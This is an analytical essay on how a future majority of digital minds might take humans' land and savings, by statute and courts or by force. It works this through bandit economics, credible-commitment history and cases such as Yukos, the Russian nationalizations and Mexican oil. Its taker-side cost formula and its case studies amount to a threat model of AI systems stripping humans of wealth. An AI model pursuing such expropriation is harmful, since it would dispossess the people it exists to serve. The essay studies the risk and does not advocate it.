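# Taking human wealth by law or by force in a world with a digital majority

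## The question, the terms and a way to compare costs

Expropriation means taking property from its owners against their will, with or without payment. Governments expropriate when they nationalize an oil company or take farmland for a road, and soldiers do it when they seize goods from a warehouse at gunpoint. Historians and economists have long puzzled over why rulers with plenty of soldiers so often use statutes, registries and courts. The same question applies to a possible future in which minds that run on computers do nearly all the work and humans live on what they own. If those minds wanted the humans' land, shares and savings, would they take them through laws and taxes or by force?

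A digital mind is any mind that runs on computers, whether an AI or an emulation of a human brain. The economist Robin Hanson calls an emulation of a particular brain an "em". A society has a digital majority when its digital minds outnumber its biological humans, meaning humans who live in biological bodies.

Such a majority could arise quickly. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that anyone with the hardware can copy software exactly, and that manufacturers will keep building hardware as long as its output pays for it. Population growth that takes humans centuries might then take a fraction of one human lifetime. Digital minds would also cost less to maintain than human bodies, and could think thousands of times faster. If their makers kept producing them until an extra mind earned only what it cost to run, wages would fall towards that level,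 which may be too little for a human to live on. Hanson, speaking on The Jim Rutt Show, guessed that an economy of brain emulations would double roughly every month, while today's economy doubles about every fifteen years.

People who cannot earn a living wage can still be rich if they own things. Bryan Caplan, reporting at Econlib on a conversation with Hanson, described a future in which humans consume well above subsistence while the far more numerous machines earn only enough to subsist. The essay *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* borrows a comparison with the landed aristocracies of the past, a small class living on rents from a large productive population. Dwarkesh Patel, on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, prefers the comparison with pensioners. An American with a six-figure income gives roughly a fifth of it to old people, not out of any special love for them but because paying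 is easier than the alternatives. On this view, everything humans have left depends on contracts, property rights and tax law surviving. A reply under Patel's post objects that few or no groups have kept their political power after losing all their economic power, and cites the European aristocracy.

Nobody knows whether any of this will happen. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts, whose median estimates were a 90 percent chance that digital minds are possible in principle, a 65 percent chance that they will exist by 2100 and a 20 percent chance that they will exist by 2030. The survey defined digital minds as computer systems capable of subjective experience, which is narrower than this report's definition. Whether a digital mind feels anything hardly matters to the question of property, so long as it can own things, vote, sue or command a police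 force.

### Hanson's retirement comparison

Hanson raised the property question in October 2009 in *Prefer Law to Values*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He had just attended a workshop where two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values, and he thought they had missed the big picture. He compared the problem to choosing a new country after having to leave your own. You would look for people you like, cheap goods, a market for your skills, and protection against theft and violence, rather than read surveys of what the locals value. If you were retiring, you would no longer need the market for your skills. Hanson argued that humans among vastly more capable robots would be like retirees, with little to sell and good reason to care mainly that their neighbours respect property.

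Hanson said humans could expect a long and prosperous retirement only if the robots kept the peace with them under the same law the robots used among themselves. An early reply, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, argued that a powerful AI which wanted humans to have what they want would be far better for them than one that merely traded with them. That is surely true as a reason to hope for such an AI, but Hanson was asking what would protect humans if its values did not match theirs.

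Hanson himself touched on the argument's weaker spot when discussing immigration into a democracy, where newcomers might vote to overturn the law under which you prosper. A retiree whose neighbours scrupulously obey the law can still lose the house if those neighbours write the law. Hanson later developed his argument at more length for ems, and a version of it for AIs is the subject of the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026).

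### Legal and forcible seizure

A legal seizure differs from a forcible one in four ways. It is based on a published rule that owners could in principle have read beforehand. A ministry or court applies the rule in its own name. That authority follows a procedure, which may include notices, hearings or assessments. Finally, someone changes the recorded title in the land register, the share register or the bank's ledger, so that a later buyer can rely on it. In a forcible seizure, the taker first gets possession by violence or the immediate threat of it, with no such procedure beforehand.

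Calling a seizure "legal" here does not imply approval. A seizure can have all four marks and still be a robbery that the owner had no chance of stopping. Scholars use the term "authoritarian legalism" for rulers' use of statutes and courts that do not effectively bind the rulers.

Taking by law and taking by force are two ends of a scale, since every statute is backed by force. If an owner ignores an eviction order, the state eventually removes him by force. Many cases fall in between. In a forced sale, the owner signs a valid contract at a low price because the state has left him no real choice. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes the forced loans raised by the Stuart kings of seventeenth-century England. Each loan had a stated sum, interest rate and repayment date, but the Crown obtained the money under threat and no lender could make it repay on time.

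Recorded title probably matters most to a taker who wants to use the wealth. Soldiers can eat stolen grain without papers, but a field, a company or a bond is worth much less to someone who cannot sell it or borrow against it. Buyers and lenders will want a title that the next government is likely to accept.

### Olson's two bandits

The economist Mancur Olson proposed a reason, other than conscience, why the strong hold back. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) starts with China in the 1920s, where the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his territory and used his army to suppress bandits, including the substantial force of a roving bandit known as White Wolf. Apparently most people in Feng's domain much preferred him to the bandits, even though he stole from them continuously and roving bandits soon moved on.

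Olson argues that a roving bandit takes whatever he finds and moves on. People who expect such visits produce little, so there is soon little to steal. A stationary bandit holds one territory and expects to be there next year. He collects more in total by taking only part of what his subjects produce, because they then have a reason to produce it. He also keeps other thieves away, because they would steal from the people who supply his revenue. Olson regarded the resulting taxes as regular theft, but the subjects gain from the regularity.

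This restraint depends on how long the ruler expects to stay in power. One who expects to fall next year has the same incentives as a roving bandit. By Olson's rule, a ruler profits from confiscating any asset worth more than the tax it would yield during his remaining time in power. For example, an estate might be worth 100 and pay 4 a year in tax (invented figures, ignoring interest). A ruler who expects ten more years in power would collect 40 by taxing the estate and 100 by seizing it. One who expects fifty more years would collect 200 by taxing it, so he does better to leave it alone.

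How much a taker takes also depends on its share of national income. In Olson's arithmetic, an autocrat who collects a third of that income stops raising taxes when the last dollar collected shrinks it by three dollars, because his third of the loss cancels his gain. A ruling majority that collects the same share in taxes and earns another third in the market would lose two dollars at that point to gain one, so it stops sooner. By this reasoning, a digital majority that earned nearly all the market income should be careful about anything that damages production.

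But Olson's subjects are the producers, and the bandit limits what he takes because they would work less if he took more. The biological humans in the scenario produce almost nothing. Taking their land would not make them work less, since they don't work, though it might do some harm if they were still choosing which ventures to fund. Most of the damage would have to come through other owners, digital minds who see the seizure and start to wonder whether their own holdings are safe.

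Tyler Cowen raised a different objection in Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006). Olson treats the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximizer, but Stalin and Mao, who were clearly stationary bandits, did not act like one. The objection limits every calculation of this type, because these calculations can describe only a taker who wants the wealth, and some takers have mainly wanted to break the owners or get rid of them.

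### Promises that rulers can keep

Even a ruler who would gain from leaving property alone has to convince its owners that he will. A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because breaking it would hurt the person who made it. Olson thought an autocrat's promises could never be completely credible, because no judge in the country can overrule him and he may at any time have reason to think only of the short term.

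North and Weingast based their account of commitment on English royal borrowing. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. When the year ended, he paid the interest but refused to return the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. He then paid no interest for several years. In 1624 the Crown cut the rate to 8 percent on its own authority, and the lenders waited until 1628 for their money. In the Stop of the Exchequer in 1672, Charles II partly repudiated debts of more than £1 million.

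North and Weingast name two situations in which a king may seize wealth even though it hurts his reputation with future lenders. The first is a war for survival, when he needs money now more than he needs loans later. The second is when he finds another source of funds and no longer depends on the people he takes from. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale. The second situation is more worrying for humans in a digital economy, because their savings would be a shrinking share of the available capital.

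After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament's side replaced James II with William and Mary, the Crown could not change its agreements without the consent of Parliament, which represented people with wealth. Judges became independent of the Crown. For each new long-term loan, a statute set aside a tax to pay the interest. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, while the rate on long-term loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to 3 percent in the 1730s. North and Weingast inferred that lenders had come to see the government as a much safer borrower, because they offered it far more money at lower interest rates.

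Economic historians have disputed this ever since, and the evidence from interest rates has proved the weakest part of the argument. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790*, found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, moved together with Dutch rates, and were no lower than those of European countries that protected property less. Sussman (2022), in *Financial Developments in London in the Seventeenth Century*, found from the account books of the Corporation of London, the City's government, that the rates it paid had fallen by 3.5 percentage points during the century, before the Revolution and in parallel with Amsterdam's.

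Other critics doubt that property was the issue. *Political and Institutional Development in England* (Koyama 2026) reviews this literature, including Gregory Clark's finding that returns on farmland stayed stable through both the Civil War and 1688. Koyama thinks the settlement mattered less for securing property than for establishing a solid coalition of elites who had stopped fighting over religion, foreign policy and the king's powers. In *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, David Stasavage argues that giving several bodies a veto can make a government's promises more credible, depending on which interests the parties represent and how they combine.

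A narrower version of the thesis holds up better. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, thinks the Stuarts' main failing was that nobody trusted them to respect Parliament's rights, rather than their subjects' property. After 1688 Parliament granted taxes only for short periods, and Cox estimates that the share of Crown income it could threaten to cut off rose from 7 percent under James II to 69 percent under William and Mary. William also gave Parliament a veto over new debt in 1693. Long-term funded debt, which had been zero until that year, reached £1.2 million in 1695 and £29.6 million in 1715. Annual tax receipts had averaged £1.53 million under the restored Stuarts and tripled by 1700. War explains only part of the borrowing, since Parliament was still authorizing loans worth 46 percent of royal income in 1699–1700, after the fighting had stopped,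 compared with about 5 percent before the Revolution.

Cox also explains why interest rates are a poor test. A lender who distrusts a king gains little by charging him more, because a higher rate gives the king a stronger reason to default. It is safer to lend less, for a shorter time, or not at all. The main cost to an untrustworthy ruler is therefore the loans that nobody offers him, which do not appear in records of interest rates.

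This seems right, and it means that lost trust has a real cost that is hard to measure, even in the case economists have studied most. Clark's farmland result is another reason for caution, since the Crown cheated its lenders for decades with no visible effect on the return to land. Perhaps landowners did not see themselves as being in the same position as the City's moneylenders. Digital owners might likewise not see themselves as being in the same position as human owners.

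### The comparison

A taker choosing between law and force can compare the two with one formula:

net gain = t × s × W − e − r

W is the value of the wealth the taker is after. The usable share, s, is the part of W that reaches the taker after owners flee with, hide or destroy some of it and the taker's agents steal some. The delay discount, t, is 1 if the wealth arrives at once and falls the longer the taker waits. The enforcement cost, e, covers finding assets, paying agents and overcoming resistance. The trust cost, r, is what the taker's own side loses because others fear for their property and invest or cooperate less. None of these terms counts the harm to the owners, so a large net gain doesn't show that anyone should take the wealth.

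The figures below are invented, to show how the terms work together.

| | By law | By force |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted wealth, W | 100 | 100 |
| Usable share, s | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Delay discount, t | 0.85 | 1 |
| Proceeds, t × s × W | 68 | 55 |
| Enforcement cost, e | 5 | 20 |
| Trust cost, r | 8 | 25 |
| Net gain | 55 | 10 |

Force is better than law only on delay. It loses almost half of the wealth to flight, damage and looting, needs more guards, and frightens more bystanders. Even if a forcible taker captured all of W, these costs would leave it with a net 55, the same as the law. Different numbers could reverse the order. Cheap automated policing, for example, would first lower e. The law could also end up with the smaller usable share, because a published bill gives owners notice and some kinds of wealth can leave the country before it passes.

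Delay may be the least important term in a human economy. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, t = 0.85 corresponds to a wait of a little over three years, and the legal route in the example would have to take about twenty-five years before force was worth as much to the taker. For a taker that could double its money every month, as in Hanson's guess about ems, 0.85 corresponds to a wait of one week. Force would then be worth as much as the legal route if the legal route took just under two months, which is less time than most courts need to schedule a hearing. These figures assume that the assets don't grow in the meantime. If the humans hold shares in the same fast-growing economy, the shares gain value during the case, and the taker loses much less by waiting.

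Different records bear on different terms. The dates of a statute, a judgment and a transfer of title give t. The term s can be estimated by comparing what owners lost with what the treasury received, using auction prices, reports of smuggling and prosecutions of officials who stole seized property. Evidence on e includes budgets and head counts of police, troops and clerks, as well as accounts of resistance. Evidence on r includes loan volumes, investment, land prices and the English material. Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* also bears on r, because it claims that once expropriation becomes normal, everyone fears being next. Olson's point about horizons affects how heavily r counts, since most of the trust cost falls in later years and a taker who won't be around then can ignore it.

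Of the four, r will be the hardest to estimate from history. Confiscations leave records, but there is usually no record of a ruler who considered the likely damage to credit and left the owners alone. The surviving cases therefore lean towards takers who thought the trust cost was low or did not care about it.

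## Yukos and why authoritarian governments seize through courts

In 2003 Yukos was Russia's largest oil company, and its chief executive, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, was the country's richest man. By the end of 2007 Yukos no longer existed, and the state oil company Rosneft owned most of its former assets. The Russian government had enough soldiers to occupy all of Yukos's wells, but it relied mostly on tax inspectors, bailiffs and judges. Scholars of authoritarian courts offer several explanations for such choices.

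### How the Russian state took Yukos

Police arrested Platon Lebedev, Khodorkovsky's business partner, in July 2003. On 25 October armed agents boarded Khodorkovsky's plane at Novosibirsk and arrested him too, on charges that included fraud and tax evasion. He had been funding opposition parties and had confronted President Vladimir Putin about corruption at a televised meeting.

The tax case came next. Yukos had been selling its oil through trading companies registered in low-tax regions of Russia, so most of the profit was taxed at low rates. In April 2004 the tax ministry declared these companies shams, treated their sales as Yukos's, and demanded 99 billion roubles (about $3.4 billion) in tax, interest and penalties for the year 2000. A Moscow court upheld the demand the following month. The ministry then made similar demands for later years, with doubled penalties because Yukos now counted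 as a repeat offender. Its demands eventually passed $24 billion, more than half of it value-added tax on exported oil. Oil exports are normally exempt from this tax, but the traders had claimed the exemption in their own names, and the ministry would not let Yukos claim it even though it treated the sales as Yukos's.

Yukos could not raise such sums quickly, partly because the courts had frozen its assets. Bailiffs put Yuganskneftegaz, the unit that pumped about 60 percent of the company's oil, up for auction. The state gas company, Gazprom, planned to bid with a loan from Western banks. A few days before the sale, Yukos filed for bankruptcy in Houston, Texas, where a judge temporarily barred Gazprom and the banks from taking part, and the banks pulled out.

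The only bid at the auction on 19 December 2004 came from Baikalfinansgroup, a company unknown in the oil industry and registered about two weeks earlier in the provincial city of Tver. It bought 76.79 percent of Yuganskneftegaz for 261 billion roubles, or about $9.4 billion. Within days Rosneft bought Baikalfinansgroup. The price implied that all of Yuganskneftegaz was worth roughly $12 billion. Dresdner Kleinwort Wasserstein, the bank the government had hired to value the company, had valued it at $14.7 billion to $17.3 billion.

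A court convicted Khodorkovsky in 2005, and he spent ten years in prison. In 2006 another court declared Yukos bankrupt, and the receiver auctioned its remaining assets. The Moscow Times (2014) reported that the company had once been worth $40 billion and that most of its assets went to Rosneft, whose head was an ally of Putin.

This seizure had three of the four marks of a legal one. A ministry and several courts acted in their own names, they followed a procedure, and the share register changed. The fourth mark is in doubt because it is unclear whether Yukos could have read the rule beforehand, and judges outside Russia later spent years on that question.

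### What foreign judges made of the case

The European Court of Human Rights ruled on the merits in 2011. IENE's *Yukos* (2014) summarizes the ruling as finding that the penalties were excessive and that the company had too little time to prepare its defence. Its lawyers had been given four days to study a file of about 43,000 pages. Some of the penalties for 2000 were also retroactive. Russia's three-year limit on tax penalties had run out, and its Constitutional Court created an exception in 2005, after the ministry had imposed the penalties. But the judges accepted that Yukos's trading arrangements broke Russian tax law and rejected the claim that the tax case was a pretext for destroying the company.

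According to Waters, the same court ordered Russia in July 2014 to pay the shareholders €1,866,104,634, plus €300,000 in costs. McCarthy's *OAO Neftyanaya Kompaniya Yukos v. Russia* (2014) attributes about €1.3 billion of the total to the retroactive penalties.

An arbitration tribunal in The Hague reached a much harsher conclusion the same month, finding that Russia's main aim was to bankrupt Yukos and move its assets to state companies. It heard the case under the Energy Charter Treaty, which lets foreign investors bring claims against a state outside that state's courts. The tribunal awarded the former majority shareholders about $50 billion, after reducing the damages by a quarter because Yukos had abused the low-tax regions.

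The tribunal's award was about twenty times the size of the Strasbourg one, for largely the same events. This is partly because the two bodies were compensating different losses, but much of the gap depends on whether the judges thought the tax debts were mostly genuine. If they did, Russia owed compensation only for excessive and hasty enforcement, rather than for the value of the whole company. The tax claims and court rulings therefore gave Russia some protection even before foreign judges, which it would not have had if it had sent soldiers to seize the wells.

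Russia fought the larger award in the Dutch courts for a decade. A district court annulled it in 2016. According to the Jerusalem Post, The Hague's appeal court reinstated it in 2020, the Supreme Court upheld most of that ruling in 2021 but sent one narrow issue to a court in Amsterdam, and that court dismissed Russia's remaining claim in February 2024. Russia had alleged that the shareholders committed fraud during the arbitration, but Pinsent Masons, a law firm, says it lost because it raised the claim too late. The Supreme Court rejected the last appeal on 17 October 2025. *Final verdict in the ‘Yukos case’* (2025), an analysis from the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw, puts the debt with interest at more than $65 billion. Russia has refused to pay. In 2017 it obtained a ruling from its own Constitutional Court that paying the Strasbourg award would be unconstitutional.

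### The prosecutors' suits since 2022

Since the invasion of Ukraine, Russian prosecutors have used courts to take companies on a far larger scale. They filed a record 27 expropriation suits in 2023, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *War and fleece* (2024). By March 2025 the state had taken 411 companies through 100 lawsuits, according to a later Novaya Gazeta Europe study cited in The New Times' *In three years, prosecutors seized 411 companies* (2025).

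The most recent count is by the Russian law firm NSP, reported in The Moscow Times' *Власти изъяли у собственников и национализировали компании еще на триллион рублей* (2026). The state took private assets worth 980 billion roubles in the first eight months of 2026, down from about 2 trillion in the same months of 2025 and 3.1 trillion in all of that year. But courts heard more anti-corruption suits, with 13 in 2024, 45 in 2025 and 54 by the end of August 2026. An NSP partner explained that the state already controls many of the large companies, so prosecutors increasingly go after former officials, whatever their wealth, and people connected to them.

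The nationalization of Rusagro, a large agricultural company, probably makes up more than half of the 2026 total. A Moscow court ordered it in May, and the Interior Ministry valued the assets taken from the company's founder, Vadim Moshkovich, at 550 billion roubles. The Moscow Times' *Russia Confiscates $7.6Bln in Assets in Largest Nationalization Yet* (2026) reports an estimated total of 6.5 trillion roubles, or about $90 billion, since the invasion. These totals are rough because Russia keeps no central register of nationalized assets and some hearings are closed. The prosecutors' figure for 2025, which TASS reported as 2.5 trillion roubles, is well below NSP's.

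OSW's *Putin's elite divides the spoils in Russia* (2025) describes how the suits work. The security service and investigators supply material on an owner's foreign residence, alleged corruption or the way he acquired the company in the 1990s. The prosecutor's office sues, and the courts nearly always agree. By 2025 cases took one or two months on average, and courts often ruled at the first hearing. The judgment on the gold producer Yuzhuralzoloto came eight days after the claim. In May 2025 the Constitutional Court ruled that the time limit for challenging an old privatization starts when prosecutors discover a violation rather than at the sale, which in practice removes the limit. The same court did something very similar to the limit on tax penalties twenty years earlier.

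With courts this quick, delay costs the taker little: at a discount rate of 5 percent a year, waiting two months loses less than 1 percent of the value. A government that already controls its judges therefore gives up very little by going to court.

The share of the value that the taker can use is harder to estimate. OSW cites an estimate that the state seized 157 companies worth 1.1 trillion roubles in 2024, while the budget received about 130 billion from privatization sales that year. The state still held many of the companies, so the comparison understates what it gained, but the treasury is clearly not the main beneficiary. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Members of Putin’s inner circle routinely handed control of Russia’s largest expropriated* (2026) examined the 50 largest seized companies awaiting sale. Structures linked to Arkady Rotenberg, a childhood friend of Putin, controlled at least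 11 of them, and people linked to Dmitry Patrushev, the son of a former security chief, headed another ten. The usable share is small if the taker is the Russian budget, but it could be quite large if the taker is the circle around Putin.

### What a dictator gets from courts

The standard list of answers is in *Rule by Law* (2008), a collection that the legal scholars Tom Ginsburg and Tamir Moustafa edited. Their introduction gives five uses of courts to an authoritarian ruler:

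- controlling society and sidelining opponents
- supporting the ruler's claim to legitimacy
- keeping officials in line and factions of the elite together
- encouraging trade and investment
- carrying out unpopular policies at some distance from the ruler

Moustafa's main case is Egypt, where Anwar Sadat's government set up a fairly independent constitutional court in 1979 to reassure investors who remembered the nationalizations of the previous two decades. The court protected property, but its independence also allowed it to strike down election laws that the government wanted to keep.

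Several of these uses fit Yukos. The criminal trial removed Khodorkovsky, who might have become a political rival. Many Russians thought the businessmen of the 1990s had robbed the country, so they were receptive to a tax case against the richest of them. Using the courts also let Putin distance himself somewhat from the decision. When business leaders protested at Khodorkovsky's arrest, Putin refused to bargain over it, told them to stop the hysteria and said that only a court could decide.

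None of this quite explains the auction, because the government could have jailed Khodorkovsky and claimed credit for catching a tax cheat without breaking up his company through such detailed procedures. The ruler's need to control his officials seems to explain the auction better, and it fits the cases since 2022 better still. If any general or governor could take a factory by force, the ruler would soon lose track of who had what, and his subordinates would fight over it. When every seizure has to go through the prosecutor's office, he can decide who gets what. The courts can also give a losing faction a way to object. OSW reports that the owners of a machine-tool plant in Ivanovo lost it to the state in March 2024 and won it back on appeal, even though Rostec, the state arms conglomerate, wanted it. OSW reads this as a possible sign that others in the elite had tired of Rostec's expansion.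 One case is thin evidence, but it is hard to see why anyone would appeal if the courts could never change the outcome.

Ernst Fraenkel, who practised labour law in Berlin until 1938, gave an earlier account of how lawless power and working courts can coexist. His book *The Dual State* (1941) described Nazi Germany as containing a "normative state", in which ordinary courts still enforced contracts and most property rights, and a "prerogative state", in which the political authorities did as they liked. The political authorities decided which matters fell under the prerogative state, and they had removed Jews from the protection of ordinary law altogether. Businesses could plan and invest as long as their affairs stayed in the normative state.

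Russia resembles this. Its commercial courts settle a huge number of routine disputes in which the Kremlin has no interest, but they also heard the Yukos tax case. Both halves of Fraenkel's state used the same courts, and an owner could not tell from the summons which half he was dealing with. The prerogative has since taken a more open form too. In August 2026 Putin signed Decree No. 604. Meduza's *Here’s what we know about Putin’s decree empowering the Russian state* (2026) explains that the decree lets the state put critical facilities under temporary management if their owners have not protected them adequately, which in practice means against Ukrainian drones. No court has to make a finding first, though the process keeps a legal form, with a numbered decree and a named administrator.

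Kim Lane Scheppele's *Autocratic Legalism* (2018) describes elected leaders who use their majorities to rewrite constitutions and capture courts, with Hungary as her leading example. Each change looks lawful by itself, so critics have trouble identifying when the law was broken. Yukos fits her account imperfectly, because the government hardly needed new statutes when it had judges willing to reinterpret old ones. Still, her account helps explain why the Strasbourg court, which examined the case one complaint at a time, found several violations but no overall plot.

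### Law as a signal to other owners

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), by Barry Weingast, models how citizens can restrain a ruler. The ruler faces two groups and loses power if both resist him together. If only one resists, it fails and suffers a loss for trying. The ruler can therefore rob one group as long as the other doesn't help it resist. To use invented numbers, suppose the second group would lose 1 unit by joining the resistance and 3 units by being robbed itself. It gains by joining only if staying out would raise its own chance of being robbed by more than about 33 percentage points.

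The two groups may also disagree about what counts as robbery. *What Is Law?* (2012), by Gillian Hadfield and Weingast, argues that law solves this problem. People punish wrongdoers mostly by refusing to deal with them, which works only if enough others do so at once. A clear public rule lets each person predict what the others will treat as a wrong. On this account, a rule can restrain even a strong ruler, because when he breaks it, everyone sees the breach and knows that everyone else has seen it.

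The Yukos case suggests how a ruler can use the same mechanism in reverse. If troops had seized the oilfields, every rich Russian would have known what had happened and that all the others knew it too. A tax case was ambiguous. Putin might have been coming for all of them, or Yukos might simply have cheated more brazenly and meddled in politics. Rival oil companies had also used the low-tax regions, so they could not tell from the charge whether they were safe. They did not organize any resistance. Sibneft backed out of its merger with Yukos, and in 2005 its owners sold it to Gazprom for $13 billion.

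Russian owners apparently understand the problem. In December 2025 their main lobby gave Putin a letter about the seizures, and its head, Alexander Shokhin, told the newspaper Kommersant that owners wanted "a clear formula that would not leave room for interpretation by the courts". The Moscow Times' *Russian Business Leaders Ask Putin to Ease Wave of Nationalizations* (2025), which relays the interview, also reports his complaint that prosecutors can now take almost any property by declaring that its ownership violates citizens' right to a decent life. NSP's breakdown of seizures to mid-2025, reported by The Moscow Times (2025), includes 621.5 billion roubles' worth taken for "ineffective management". Owners cannot easily agree that the state has crossed a line when the line is that vague. The coordination account seems to me the best explanation of why the Kremlin has not given them the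 formula.

### Reassurance, or a title that others would accept

The legal form did little to calm investors at first. Moscow's main share index lost roughly a fifth of its value in the days after Khodorkovsky's arrest. In 2004, the year of the tax bills and the auction, the index rose about 8 percent, while the oil price rose by about a third and emerging markets as a whole rose by more than 20 percent. Russia's central bank recorded a net private capital outflow of roughly $9 billion that year.

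Investors' fright did not last. The index rose by more than 80 percent in 2005, and net private capital inflows exceeded $40 billion in 2006. Oil prices were climbing steeply, so these figures don't show whether investors had accepted the official story or just wanted a share of the oil money. They suggest that taking one very large company, by legal means and in a boom, reduced investors' trust only modestly and briefly. Nobody can observe how much trust an open military seizure would have destroyed.

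A rival view is that the procedure was mainly for the buyer's benefit. To export the oil, borrow against the fields and sell its own shares abroad, Rosneft needed a title that foreign courts and banks would accept. The Houston order had already frightened off Gazprom's lenders, and putting an unknown company between the auction and Rosneft may have been meant to protect Rosneft from similar orders. In July 2006 Rosneft raised more than $10 billion in a share sale that included a London listing, and BP bought some of the shares. Yukos had asked the High Court in London to block the listing and lost.

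The new title did not hold everywhere. In 2007 an Amsterdam court refused to recognize the Russian bankruptcy, which kept the receiver from taking Yukos's Dutch subsidiary and its foreign assets. But the oilfields were worth far more than those assets, and the new title to the oilfields has held for two decades.

Since 2022, sanctions have cut Russia off from Western capital markets. If prosecutors went to court mainly to satisfy Western banks and judges, they should have stopped, but they now sue more often. Foreign acceptance therefore cannot be the main reason for the current suits, though it may well have been for Yukos. Domestic buyers and lenders also want good title, but they no longer seem very convinced by the court procedure. The Public's *In Russia, authorities have begun seizing assets from billionaires*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the state failed to sell its stake of about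 67 percent in Yuzhuralzoloto, and that Moscow's Domodedovo Airport sold for roughly half its initial price after an earlier auction drew no buyers, although high interest rates and the war would also depress prices.

The loss of trust also looks greater than it was after Yukos, because loyalty no longer protects an owner. Research by the analytical centre Cedar, reported in bne IntelliNews' *Nationalisation hits 10% of Russian billionaires*, found that 30 of 311 Russian billionaires faced nationalization, attempted nationalization or a forced sale between 2014 and 2025. NV's *No one is safe*, summarizing The Wall Street Journal, reports that seizures made up 40 percent of the value of all Russian mergers and acquisitions in 2026, up from 7 percent in 2024, and that the erosion of property rights has put off even Chinese investors. All of these seizures had case numbers and most had a judge's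 signature, but owners seem to have judged their risk by how often the state took companies, and from whom.

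## Nationalization of foreign-owned companies and the fight over compensation

The former majority owners of Yukos could sue Russia in The Hague because they held their shares through foreign companies. Local owners often lack such options. Twentieth-century governments that took foreign oilfields and mines mostly did so by statute or decree, and many promised to pay. How much they eventually paid depended a good deal on the pressure that the owners and their home governments could apply from abroad.

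### Mexican oil, 1938

In 1937 foreign companies pumped nearly all of Mexico's oil. El Águila, a subsidiary of Royal Dutch Shell, produced around 60 percent of it, and American firms such as Standard Oil of New Jersey produced most of the rest. That December a labour board ordered the companies to raise wages and benefits by about 26 million pesos a year. The Supreme Court upheld the order, the companies still refused to comply, and on 18 March 1938 President Lázaro Cárdenas expropriated them by decree. He relied on a 1936 statute that let the government base compensation on the tax valuation and take up to ten years to pay.

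The companies refused to ship Mexican oil, pressed suppliers to withhold equipment and sued to seize cargoes in foreign ports. The US Treasury suspended its regular purchases of Mexican silver. Mexico broke off relations with Britain after receiving insulting British notes, and sold oil to Germany and Italy instead.

The American companies estimated their losses at roughly $200 million, including oil still in the ground, which Mexico regarded as already belonging to the nation. One of them, Sinclair, settled in 1940 for $8.5 million. In 1942 an American and a Mexican expert jointly valued the remaining American property at about $24 million, and Mexico finished paying that sum, with interest, in 1947. That year it also promised El Águila's owners $81 million, which came to about $130 million with interest by the last instalment in 1962.

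Noel Maurer estimated the value of the American companies' assets in *The Empire Struck Back* (2011) and concluded that, despite appearances, Mexico had more than fully compensated them. He argues that they did this well because they had manoeuvred a reluctant President Roosevelt into backing them. Mexican oil output had fallen by about three quarters since 1921, so the companies' $200 million claim was probably an opening bid. The fraction of a claim that a government pays is therefore a poor measure of how well the owners did.

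Mexico also gained from settling. Alongside the November 1941 agreement that set up the valuation, the United States provided $40 million to support the peso, lent $30 million for roads, and resumed its regular silver purchases. It offered these terms because it wanted a friendly neighbour in the coming war.

### The rival rules on compensation

The best-known rule on compensation came from a dispute over Mexican farmland. Cárdenas was also redistributing large estates, some of them American-owned. In August 1938, the US Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, told Mexico that no government could expropriate private property without "prompt, adequate, and effective payment". Under the Hull formula, the owner must soon receive the property's full value in money that can be spent abroad.

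Mexico's foreign minister, Eduardo Hay, had answered an earlier note by denying that international law required immediate payment for property taken under a general reform that treated Mexicans and foreigners alike. He was defending a version of the Calvo doctrine. Carlos Calvo, an Argentine jurist, had argued in 1868 that foreigners are entitled only to the same treatment as nationals, in local courts, and may not ask their home governments to intervene. Mexico's constitution went further by requiring a foreigner who acquired land to promise not to seek his government's protection over it, and to forfeit the land if he did.

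If Mexico pays its own citizens nothing for property it takes, a foreigner there also gets nothing under Calvo's rule but may be paid in full under Hull's.

The United Nations General Assembly reached a compromise in December 1962 with Resolution 1803, which passed by 87 votes to 2. The resolution recognizes a state's right to nationalize for reasons of public utility, security or national interest, but requires the state to pay "appropriate compensation" under both its own rules and international law. Both camps could accept "appropriate" because they did not have to agree on what it meant. In 1974, over the opposition of the United States and five other Western governments, a larger bloc of developing countries passed a charter that left compensation to the nationalizing state's own law and courts.

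Yet many of the same developing countries were signing, or would soon sign, bilateral investment treaties that contained something close to the Hull formula. Andrew Guzman argued in *Why LDCs Sign Treaties That Hurt Them* (1998) that poor countries as a group did better by resisting Hull's rule, but that each one alone could attract investors from its rivals by making a promise that foreign tribunals would enforce. Weak states used the treaties because their own courts could not make such a promise credible.

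### Chilean copper, 1971

In July 1971 the Chilean Congress voted unanimously to amend the constitution and nationalize the big copper mines. The state already owned about half of the largest ones, and three American companies, Anaconda, Kennecott and Cerro, owned most of the rest. The amendment set compensation at book value as of the end of 1970, payable over up to thirty years, but it let President Salvador Allende deduct "excess profits" going back to 1955.

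Allende counted any annual return above 12 percent of book value as excess profit, which came to a total of $774 million. El Teniente, the mine Kennecott had built up, had a book value of about $319 million. The Comptroller General deducted $198 million that came from an earlier revaluation, about $20 million for assets in poor condition, and $410 million of excess profits. By this arithmetic, the mine's owners owed Chile about $310 million. The calculation also gave negative figures for Anaconda's two main mines. Only the owners of two newer mines were due any compensation, about $28 million in total.

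All of this was legal in form, with an amendment, a named official and a published calculation. But the rule that made 1955 profits excessive did not exist in 1955, and a special tribunal decided in 1972 that it had no power to review Allende's figure. Russia's penalties against Yukos were also retroactive.

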